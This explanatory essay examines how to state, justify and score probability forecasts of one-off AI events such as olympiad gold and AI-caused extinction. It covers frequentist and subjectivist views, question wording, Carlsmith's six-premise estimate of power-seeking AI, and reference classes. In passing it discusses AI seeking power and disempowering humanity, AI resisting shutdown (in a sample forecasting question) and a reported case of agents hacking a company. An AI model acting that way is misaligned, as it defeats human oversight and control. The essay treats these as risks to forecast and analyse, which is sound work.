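# Probability forecasts of one-off AI events: how to state, justify and score them without frequencies

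## What does it mean to give a probability to an event that happens once?

A probability forecast assigns a number from 0 to 1, usually written as a percentage, to a claim whose truth the forecaster does not yet know. Weather services publish such numbers daily, and insurers use them to set prices. Both deal with kinds of events that recur often enough for people to count how frequently they happen. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) also put numbers on one-off events, such as the first AI gold medal in a mathematics contest or human extinction. These events can happen at most once and have no agreed set of similar past cases. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about what a probability means, and Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, still describes the question as open.

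### Two forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It collected forecasts from 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions.

For one question, forecasters predicted the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for high-school students. No system had done so when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* appeared, shortly before the July 2025 contest. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that month. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

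Another question, still open, is how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 0.38% and the median AI expert 3%.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches olympiad gold as early as July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | Open |

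Newer figures have not settled the disagreement. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the mean probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) attributes about 3 of those percentage points to AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask about a broader event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of this by 2100 as 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

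It is not obvious what would make any of these numbers right or wrong. AI took olympiad gold in 2025, yet a forecaster who had said 2.3% never denied that it might. If humanity is alive and well in 2101, that will fit 0.38% and 3% alike. Höltgen puts the puzzle generally: how does a prediction of 0.6 differ from one of 0.9, given that the event either happens or does not? Höltgen's own reply looks at many predictions together. Of a hundred events at 0.6 one expects about 60 to occur, and of a hundred at 0.9 about 90, so a set of forecasts is calibrated when the forecasts add up to the number of events that occurred:

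p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

Here each p is a forecast, and the matching y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set with one member, this condition becomes p = y, which only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can satisfy, so every forecast in the table fails it whatever the outcome.

People often translate 2.3% as "about one time in 43", but that doesn't explain what the 43 times are. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) raises the same problem with a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, since tomorrow happens only once. Meteorologists can answer that it rains in 70% of the tomorrows a weather service has simulated or, before computer models, that it rained on 70% of the past days that followed similar readings. Even these answers describe a model or an archive, and their link to the actual day is not completely clear. The forecasters of 2022 had no agreed set of simulated 2025s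 in which to count olympiad medals.

### The rules, and where they stop

Whatever the numbers mean, there is wide agreement on how they must fit together. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out the rules in 1933. The finite version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives it, is enough for most everyday purposes. No probability is below 0. Whatever is certain has probability 1. And if two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of the two:

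P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must therefore add up to 100%, so anyone who gives 3% to extinction caused by AI by 2100 must give 97% to its not happening. Likewise, if a forecaster spreads probability over the years in which AI might first win gold, the probabilities for all the years and for "never" must add up to 100%.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another, and the usual definition makes it a ratio:

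P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0

In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour) would arrive by 2070. The median forecast for human extinction by 2100, assuming that it did, was 1%. A single person who held both views would have to give both events a joint probability of 0.13 × 0.01, or 0.13%.

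The rules of probability let us calculate some probabilities from others, but the only starting values they give are 1 for certainty and 0 for impossibility. The superforecaster at 0.38% and the expert at 3% can both follow every rule, so the rules alone cannot show that either has made a mistake. The rules also don't define what a probability is. Length, area and mass follow them too, once the total is scaled to 1, and so does a function that assigns 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one. If probability meant that function, the right forecast for olympiad gold by July 2025 would have been 100% all along, which would not have helped anyone making a forecast in 2022.

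In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) observes that the main schools largely accept Kolmogorov's axioms, though they disagree about what "probability" means. In *Probability, interpretations of*, Humphreys (1998) doubts that they agree so fully on the axioms, and would let the subject matter of each interpretation determine its own calculus. This doubt has some merit for infinite collections, where long-run frequencies break one of Kolmogorov's stronger rules. It matters much less for a question with two possible answers, because proportions in a finite group obey the three rules above, as do the betting prices of anyone who cannot be led into a sure loss.

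### Four answers

Dawid sorts theories of probability by whether they apply it first to groups or to individual cases. The frequency view starts with groups and defines a probability as the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have. John Venn, discussing the births of boys and girls in 1876, concluded that probability "is nothing but that proportion". Richard von Mises replaced the finite count with the proportion that an endless series of trials would approach. Neither version handles single events well. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the coin came up heads in all of its tosses or in none, so the finite count gives heads a probability of 1 or 0. Von Mises held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which traces the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records two speakers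 who still argue this way. They hold that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and known mechanisms, so nobody can validly assign one to AI doom.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. In 2022, a superforecaster who gave olympiad gold by July 2025 a probability of 2.3% would have traded a one-dollar ticket on it for 2.3 cents. A domain expert who gave it 8.6% would have traded the ticket for 8.6 cents. The definition does not require the event to be repeatable, and other people can observe the price and trade on it. It is awkward to apply when the event itself would disrupt the payout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of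 August 1999 and probably could not have collected the million pounds he stood to win.

For a subjectivist, a probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief. The credence exists whether or not the person bets, and the betting price only measures it. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who developed this view in the 1920s, thought betting was a sound but limited way to measure belief, partly because placing a bet can change the opinion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the tournament's numbers as credences. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that credences, unlike frequencies, can also express lack of knowledge. It suggests explaining a credence by comparison with something familiar, such as coin flips. The median AI expert was about as confident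 of extinction by 2100 as of five heads in a row (3.1%), and the median superforecaster about as confident as of eight (0.39%). The weakness of the subjectivist view is that it permits widely different credences. De Finetti's followers ask only that a person's credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and that they change in a set way when evidence comes in, and both medians meet these requirements.

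Mathematicians can work with probabilities without answering this question. In measure theory, the general theory of length, area and volume, a probability is a measure whose total is 1. They list the possible outcomes, mark off the set in which the event occurs, and take the size of that set as the probability. The size need not represent a frequency, a price or a belief. Much applied statistics also leaves the meaning of probability unspecified, and Dawid finds it remarkable how little statisticians discuss what the probabilities in their models mean. He gives the example of a world weather model that contains a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on 24 September 2020. That pair of temperatures occurs only once, and it is unclear whether the correlation corresponds to anything in the real world. The same would be true of a 3% probability of extinction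 produced by a simulation of AI progress.

Karl Popper's propensity theory treats a probability as the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. According to *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026), the theory was an attempt to cover single events, such as the decay of one particular atom.

### Degrees of uniqueness

The line between one-off and repeated events is less clear than the term "one-off" suggests. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues that every probability is a single-case probability when somebody applies it. A patient considering a treatment will go through it once, and Alice, who holds one ticket in a million, enters one draw. A long run can count as one event, since a thousand coin tosses make a single trial of tossing a coin a thousand times. Whether repeated trials count as the same also depends on what people ignore. Spins of a roulette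 wheel look alike to players who cannot detect the differences between them, but Höltgen recalls that in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better, and used it successfully in casinos.

Events differ in how many past cases there are and how far people agree that those cases are similar. Nobody disputes which coin tosses to count. For rain tomorrow there are decades of records, though people can disagree about which past days resemble today. The American presidential election of 2020 could not happen twice, but a forecaster could count earlier elections after deciding how far back to go. Comparable cases are even harder to find for another of Dawid's examples, the raid on Osama bin Laden's hideout, which Barack Obama described as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either there or not when the president gave the order, and nobody keeps records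 of comparable houses.

An AI's first Olympiad gold was an intermediate case. It could happen only once, but forecasters could look at progress on other mathematical tests or at earlier contests between machines and people, though they did not agree on which was the right comparison. Extinction caused by AI is the extreme case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of it cannot draw on historical data as other risk assessments do, and rest on theoretical argument and expert judgment about scenarios that have never occurred. Forecasters then disagree about which reference class to use, meaning the set of past cases whose frequency is to guide the estimate.

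### Stating, justifying and scoring

Some of the disagreement over these numbers comes from confusing three tasks: stating a probability, justifying it and scoring it. Stating a probability means specifying the event and what kind of number the probability is. The tournament's extinction question specifies the event with some care, giving a cause, a date and a threshold of 5,000 survivors. Justifying a probability means giving reasons for choosing that number over another before the outcome is known. Scoring a probability means comparing it with the outcome once the question resolves, which happens when its written criteria determine that outcome.

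A forecaster can do well at one of these and badly at another. Someone who gives a probability of one in six to rolling a six with a fair die has excellent reasons, but if the six comes up, they score worse than someone who said 90% on a hunch. The superforecasters' 2.3% was clear enough to check, but it scores worse than the experts' 8.6%. We cannot tell from the medal alone whether 2.3% was a poor judgment on the evidence of 2022, though a long run of similar misses would be considerable evidence of poor judgment.

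Extinction poses a different difficulty, because forecasts of it are hard to score. Forecasters can state a probability and give reasons for it, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds no standard method for calculating it. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 until that year unless extinction happens first, in which case few people or none will be left to score it.

The objection that a probability needs prior occurrences is strongest when it concerns justification. Without a record of similar cases, a forecaster who says 3% has a harder time explaining why the figure is not 0.3% or 30%. The missing record makes the number meaningless only to someone who already believes that probabilities are frequencies. Defenders of such forecasts can also go wrong, by answering only that 3% is the expert's credence. That explains what the number is but gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.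 Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

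## How should a forecast of a one-off AI event be worded and worked out?

People can score a forecast only if they know which outcomes would make it right. Its wording must specify the event, the deadline, the criteria for deciding whether the event happened, who applies them, and how the forecaster assumes people will respond in the meantime. A claim without a deadline, such as "AI will overtake us", can never turn out false.

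How a question defines an event can change the forecast a lot. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten wondered what would count as an "AI created song" in a question about the music charts. It could mean a human composition with an AI voice, a song that humans had reworked from an AI draft, or a human song with a few AI-made loops in the background. The reader's estimates ranged from about 5% to about 80% depending on the definition.

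Even a forecast about olympiad gold left room for argument over what would count. Manifold, a site where users bet play money on forecasts, hosted a market called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, with a deadline at the end of 2025. Before that year's contest, users discussed whether a newer model could earn the medal after the fact by solving the most recent contest's problems without having seen them. One user thought it could, but left the decision to two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

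When a forecast uses a loosely defined term, its result can depend on who judges it. According to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, the investor Marc Andreessen declared in 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not acknowledged it. A forecast of AGI by mid-2026 would have come true if Andreessen judged it, but not if Altman did.

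Forecasters often don't state how they assume people will respond to a risk. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that a high estimate of a catastrophe's probability may prompt precautions that make the catastrophe less likely. They take an estimate to assume "business as usual" unless the forecaster specifies otherwise, with people about as committed to reducing the risk as they were when the forecaster made the estimate.

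A forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, given whatever precautions people actually take, has a clear meaning, but it cannot show how much those precautions achieve. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid hits Earth if nobody intervenes. Including the chance that people would deflect it lowers the estimate, but people still need to prepare. AI has no equivalent estimate without intervention, because it exists only through human action and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. From this the reader concluded, too strongly, that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless.

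### Clear criteria and the thing people care about

Narayanan and Kapoor use "outcome ambiguity" to mean the difficulty of telling whether a milestone such as AGI has been reached. Forecasters usually avoid it by substituting a test for the milestone, so their probability applies to the test. Their example is a Metaculus question by the user Anthony (2016), *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* When they wrote, the combined forecast from more than 1,300 forecasters was 96%.

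The question is about an exam, although its title suggests that machines will match human intelligence in general. Under its criteria, which Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces, three expert interviewers spend two hours asking the same questions of a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% for that exam but thought the definition too diluted to matter much for policy, since exam results do not even predict whether AI will replace workers. They would have supported making a safe transition to AGI a global priority if they had believed 96% for the broader idea in the title.

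The question was still open in November 2025, with about 2,800 forecasters and the forecast unchanged at 96%. AI had reached olympiad gold by then, but the forecast had little room left to rise. Manifold's users gave 74% to the same exam with a deadline of 2030. A machine might also be able to pass the exam years before anyone recruits the interviewers and students needed to run it.

The XPT used a human judge for one of its AGI questions. Forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar report medians of 1% for superforecasters, 3% for all experts and 9% for experts on AI, of whom only five answered. This wording avoids defining AGI by a narrow test, but forecasters must predict one man's opinion and choice of words. The question also had versions for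 2050 and 2100. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so the criteria need a substitute judge.

Bostrom's public statements show how hard such a question can be to resolve. In September 2025 he described the world as "on the track towards" AGI (Al-Sibai, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, 2025). A 2026 paper of his treats full AGI as still to come, according to Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026). That summer he described existing systems as close to the human level (Watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*). He does not affirm in any of these that AGI exists, so the question remains open with four years to run.

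In September 2026 NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* reported that Bostrom believed AI agents had become sentient, but it quoted him as saying only that it was "not impossible" that some current systems have some degree of consciousness. If a forecasting question had depended on whether he called AI sentient, two judges could have resolved it in opposite ways, one relying on the headline and the other on the quotation.

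The XPT superforecasters' forecasts changed greatly with the definition of the event. Their median date for a system that could pass four set tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an Atari game, was 2060. In a survey, they gave a 13% chance of AI able to replace human labour by 2070, but their median for "transformative AI" by that year, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak, was 3.8%. More superforecasters answered the survey than the date question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the answers.

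Surveys of AI researchers show the same effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the question's framing while keeping the definition constant could shift the answers by another 10 to 15 years. A figure for "AGI" is therefore of little use without its criteria, and readers will usually learn more from several narrow questions about the same concern than from one broad question.

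### Three formats

Forecasters can give the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date, spread probability over possible dates, or estimate how likely one event is if another happens.

| Format | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no by a date | Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% (superforecasters) |
| Distribution over dates | Arrival of the first "general AI system" | Median November 2030; middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
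| Conditional | US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 | 30% if machines reach parity by 2040; 15% if not |

A yes-or-no question is the easiest to resolve, but it discards information about timing. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 and someone who expects it never to arrive could both give 1% for 2030.

A distribution keeps that information. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users put a quarter of their probability for the first general AI system before 26 March 2028, half before 8 November 2030 and three quarters before October 2036. Earlier that year, their median had been February 2033. (Scoring a whole distribution takes a different rule from scoring one probability.)

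Some of the probability should usually go to "never". On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' medians were 1.0% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Treating these as one person's view, subtraction gives 19.5% for the years from 2031 to 2050, 54.3% for the rest of the century and 25.2% for "later or never". If the form offered only dates up to 2100, the forecaster would have to push that last quarter into the earlier years. Scaling everything up in proportion would raise the figure for 2050 to

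20.5 / 74.8 = 27.4%

and AGI would look nearer only because the form had no box for its failing to arrive.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. The pair in the table comes from Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?*, which had 52 forecasters. The 15% applies only if machines don't reach parity by 2040. Metaculus users consider parity 96% likely, so by their estimate there is a 4% chance that the 15% forecast can be scored.

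A conditional forecast also needs criteria for its condition. Metaculus users give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. To resolve that question, somebody must first decide when AGI arrived, because the five years run from that date.

### Why a condition is not a cause

We cannot conclude from the 30% and the 15% that reaching parity would double the chance of restrictions, because the same circumstances might cause both parity and restrictions. Suppose that investment in AI is equally likely to boom or to stall, and that parity itself has no effect on American policy. The numbers below are invented.

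| | Chance of parity | Chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Investment booms | 80% | 35% |
| Investment stalls | 20% | 10% |

Anyone who learns that machines have reached parity should then be 80% confident that investment boomed, and anyone who learns that they have not should be 20% confident. The conditional forecasts follow:

P(restrictions given parity) = 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%

P(restrictions given no parity) = 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 10% = 15%

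These match the Metaculus figures exactly, although parity doesn't cause anything in this example. Parity is evidence of a boom, and booms make restrictions more likely. A government that prevented parity without affecting investment would not change the chance of restrictions.

In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster might rightly expect a worse economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026, because a bad economy would help them win and might then persist. That forecast would not show whether electing them harms the economy.

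One remedy is to forecast every combination of the relevant circumstances, then compare cases that differ only in the circumstance being studied. In the invented example, the chance of restrictions in a boom is 35% whether or not machines reach parity, so the apparent effect of parity disappears. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for AI forecasting systems. The method still fails if the list omits an important common cause.

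Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to address conditional questions about investment and strategy, because a decision-maker can't learn from a bare 20% whether any action would change it. This makes forecasts more relevant, but a forecast conditional on a policy reflects both the policy's effects and the reasons a government might adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well AI forecasters handle questions about the effects of decisions in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to observe the effect directly, which nobody can do with AI policy.

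### Carlsmith's six premises

Conditional forecasts can also be multiplied together. Metaculus users give a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will come from an AI failure, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will kill at least 95% of humanity. Given a global catastrophe, the chance that it comes from an AI failure and kills at least 95% of humanity is 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5%.

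The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power against human wishes and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith divides the argument into premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

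| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
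| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure reflects Carlsmith's view of the pace of AI progress, and he invites readers to replace it with their own. He puts the second at 80% because planning and an understanding of the world seem useful for many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might do the same work. The third is lower because training might remove most power-seeking tendencies, and testing might expose the rest before deployment.

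For the fourth premise, he expects some developers to be careless and their competitors to feel pressure to follow, but he expects smaller accidents to give warning. For the fifth, he allows for recovery even after a trillion dollars of damage. He gave the sixth little thought, and considers unintended, permanent disempowerment very likely to be catastrophic for the value of humanity's future.

The result was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 56% each would be enough, but so would many other changes, so readers cannot tell which premises he had come to think more likely. With low and high estimates for the premises, the original total varied from about 1% to about 40%, which is one reason some forecasters prefer to state a range. Carlsmith also thought his premises were too imprecise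 for a prediction market.

A common objection is that long chains of premises push the answer down, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Someone who gives every premise 80% gets 51% with three premises, 26% with six and 7% with twelve, even if the longer lists only split the same story into smaller steps. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Premise 5 concerns a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning, and a forecaster who pictures today's world will probably put the figure too low.

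Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things must happen. As a check, he condensed the six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because he was used to the longer version and had tried to make his numbers consistent.

He also accepts that the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Developers might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, without strong incentives. The full calculation is therefore

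P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises) + P(catastrophe by another route)

and the first term alone is a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for other routes involving power-seeking AI. Catastrophes in which people misuse AI would come on top of that.

The lower bound holds only if the six figures are sound. If one is much too high, the true probability could be below 5%. Carlsmith sees some reason to suspect this, since detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it. The objection to long chains explains how an estimate like his could be too low, but doesn't establish that it is. The decomposition is useful for locating disagreement. Two people whose totals differ tenfold can use it to find out whether they disagree about the difficulty of building safe systems or about the chance of recovering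 from a disaster.

### Turning a vague claim into a question

To score the claim that AI could soon be out of control, a forecaster has to replace "could" with a probability, "soon" with a date and "out of control" with an event that other people can recognise. In September 2026, more than 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that AI that rapidly speeds up its own development could threaten human control of AI systems, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Such a warning can be useful to governments without being a forecast.

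A first wording of the event might be "an AI system breaks into another company's computers without its developer intending it", but this has already happened, so the question would resolve at once. In the NDTV interview, Bostrom described how a group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most people who fear a loss of control also have something worse in mind.

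Resistance to being switched off is closer to the fear, and easier to observe than a system's motives:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will an AI system keep running for at least seven days after its developer first tries to shut it down, without any person deliberately keeping it running? The question resolves yes if the developer or the UK AI Security Institute publicly confirms such an event by 31 March 2029, and no otherwise. Experiments in which the developer set out to make a system resist shutdown do not count. If the institute closes, its legal successor takes over its role. Forecasts should allow for any laws and safeguards adopted before the deadline.

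One forecaster can now answer 2% and another 20%, and in April 2029 both will know the outcome. Forecasters who care about timing could divide their probability among the eight quarters and "not by the deadline". They could also forecast the event on the condition that governments require developers to test their shutdown procedures. The difference between this forecast and the unconditional one would not measure the effect of such a law, since governments might pass it because systems had already begun to resist shutdown.

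The question still does not cover part of the original fear. It resolves no if a developer hides the event, or if hospitals and power grids depend on AI so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off, even though every system would obey. Someone worried about that dependence needs a second question, because broadening the first would make it ambiguous again.

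## What can frequencies say about an event with no precedent?

Once the question is well worded, the forecaster has to find a number, and the usual advice is to start by counting how often similar events have happened. Frequentists define probability itself as a frequency among similar cases, so for them an event with no similar cases has no probability.

### Probabilities that belong to groups

Venn's *The Logic of Chance* starts from the observation that single events can look chaotic while large numbers of them follow a steady pattern. Nobody can say whether a particular man of forty will die this year, but a life insurer can predict fairly closely how many of its forty-year-old customers will.

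Von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, built a mathematical theory on such patterns. It applies only to a "collective", an endless sequence of observations of the same kind, such as throws of a die, in which the share of each result approaches a fixed limit, its probability. The limit must also stay the same if somebody keeps only some of the throws, choosing them by a rule that looks at earlier results, such as "every throw that follows a six". (A gambler who found a rule that changed the limit would have a winning system.)

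On this definition, no single event has a probability. Von Mises refused to calculate the probability that Napoleon was a real person and not a solar myth, because that is an isolated fact and not one of a series of observations. He knew that people call such things "probable" in conversation, just as they use "energy" more loosely than physicists do. He would presumably also have refused to calculate the probability of extinction caused by AI. A forecaster could still call it improbable in the conversational sense, but the 3% would not be a probability under his theory.

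The same goes for his best-known example, the death of one man. In a group of insured men, 1.1% died in their forty-first year, but each man also belongs to other groups, such as smokers or city-dwellers, which have their own death rates. Adding more of a man's characteristics narrows the group, with no natural stopping point until he is the only member and the frequency is 0 or 1.

Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, agreed that a single-case probability strictly has no meaning, but wanted to explain why people are right to act on one. If five throws of a die in six show something other than a six, someone who predicts "not a six" every time will be right five times in six. Reichenbach called each such prediction a posit, a statement that a person treats as true without knowing whether it is. The posit's rating, 5/6, is the frequency for the whole class of throws,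 applied to a single throw.

The forecaster then has to choose which class to take a frequency from. Reichenbach's rule, as Thorn restates it in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, is to use the most specific class for which there is a reliable and fairly precise frequency. An insurer with good records on forty-year-old male smokers should use those instead of the records on all forty-year-old men.

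The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. On the usual view, an English person with consumption can infer nothing from these figures about whether Madeira would help or harm them, though Thorn argues that such inferences are often possible.

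Reichenbach's defence of applying frequencies to single events also depends on repetition. He argues that someone who repeatedly predicts the more frequent outcome will be right most of the time, but nobody can predict human extinction many times and see how often it happens. A forecaster could instead treat their forecasts of different events as the repetitions, which is the idea behind calibration.

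### The endless sequence

Nobody has thrown a die endlessly, so the limiting frequency belongs to an imaginary sequence. Von Mises replied that geometry works well with infinite lines even though every real line is finite. Reichenbach thought that a finite sequence was enough in practice, provided its frequency became stable within an observable number of trials.

In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*, Hájek argues that an imaginary sequence of trials cannot define a probability. There may be no fact about how a coin would have landed in tosses that never took place. Even if there is, a fair coin could land heads every time, and the definition would then give heads a probability of 1. The share of heads in an infinite sequence also depends on the order of the results. It approaches one half if heads and tails alternate, but two thirds if the same results are rearranged so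 that two heads come before each tail.

The comparison with geometry is reasonable for dice, because people have thrown them often enough to see each face's share of the throws settle. For extinction caused by AI, the sequence would consist of infinitely many Earths on which people develop AI, and we have seen only part of one such Earth's history. Someone who says that 3% of those Earths would end in extinction is stating a credence about hypothetical Earths.

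### Choosing a class for human extinction

A count of past human extinctions will always be zero, because no humans would be left to count one. Forecasters who want a frequency must therefore base it on something else.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff made the most thorough attempt to apply frequencies to an event with no precedent. He collected dozens of frequencies, sorted them into classes and gave more weight to those he found more plausible. The table shows the chance they imply, over fifty years, of human extinction or, for consumer products, of a serious malfunction.

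| Reference class | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species faced with a much more capable newcomer | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that once looked threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems built so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

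The average for the first class is more than a thousand times the average for the last. Both comparisons have some merit. People who worry about AI often say it could do to humans what humans did to other animals. People who don't worry can point out that AI is one more thing somebody has said might kill everyone. However, asteroids have no goals, so an estimate based on natural accidents may be too low.

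Estimates also vary within a class, because the same extinctions give different figures depending on how broadly the species responsible is described. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. If AI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, the estimate is 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape species is 6.25%. Among some 450 species of primate, the average falls to 0.11%.

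These extinctions also took thousands of years. To get a figure for fifty years, he assumes that superhuman AI would act much faster than humans did, and adjusts for the difference in computing speed.

The class of threatening inventions has another difficulty, because none of them has killed everyone and the raw frequency is 0. To avoid concluding that the next invention must be safe, he begins with an assumption about the rate that leaves some room for disaster. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

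0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven harmless inventions would give a probability of 6.25%, and 81 would give 0.61%, so counting broad categories of invention produces a higher figure than counting inventions one at a time. Another common starting assumption gives 1 / (n + 2) for n harmless inventions, nearly doubling both results. With no extinctions in the data, the answer depends largely on the starting assumption, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges.

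People who accept all his classes and weights would still have to choose how to combine the probabilities. The ordinary weighted average is about 4%, while a geometric average, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives about 0.03%. The ordinary average is higher because large probabilities dominate it. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric average is about 0.1%. Forecasters use both methods, and neither is a mistake.

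The tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% both lie between his two averages. The comparison is rough, because his figures concern the first fifty years of superhuman AI, while the tournament's forecasts allow for the possibility that it never arrives. Still, this evidence seems unable to show that either the superforecasters or the experts are wrong.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other with the reference class it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of frequencies suggests a reasonable range. The spread isn't much help here, because it depends on which classes he thought to include. His better reply is that the exercise shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. On his figures, the more weight people give to the comparison with the extinction of the megafauna,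 the more they should worry about AI. Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can then discuss whether that comparison is a good one. He offers the numbers as a starting point and expects forecasters to adjust them.

### A problem for the other schools too

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every informative interpretation of probability, including informative versions of subjectivism, and not just frequentism. Anyone who assigns a propensity to a set-up has to decide which features belong to the set-up. People who divide the possibilities into equally likely cases get different probabilities from different divisions.

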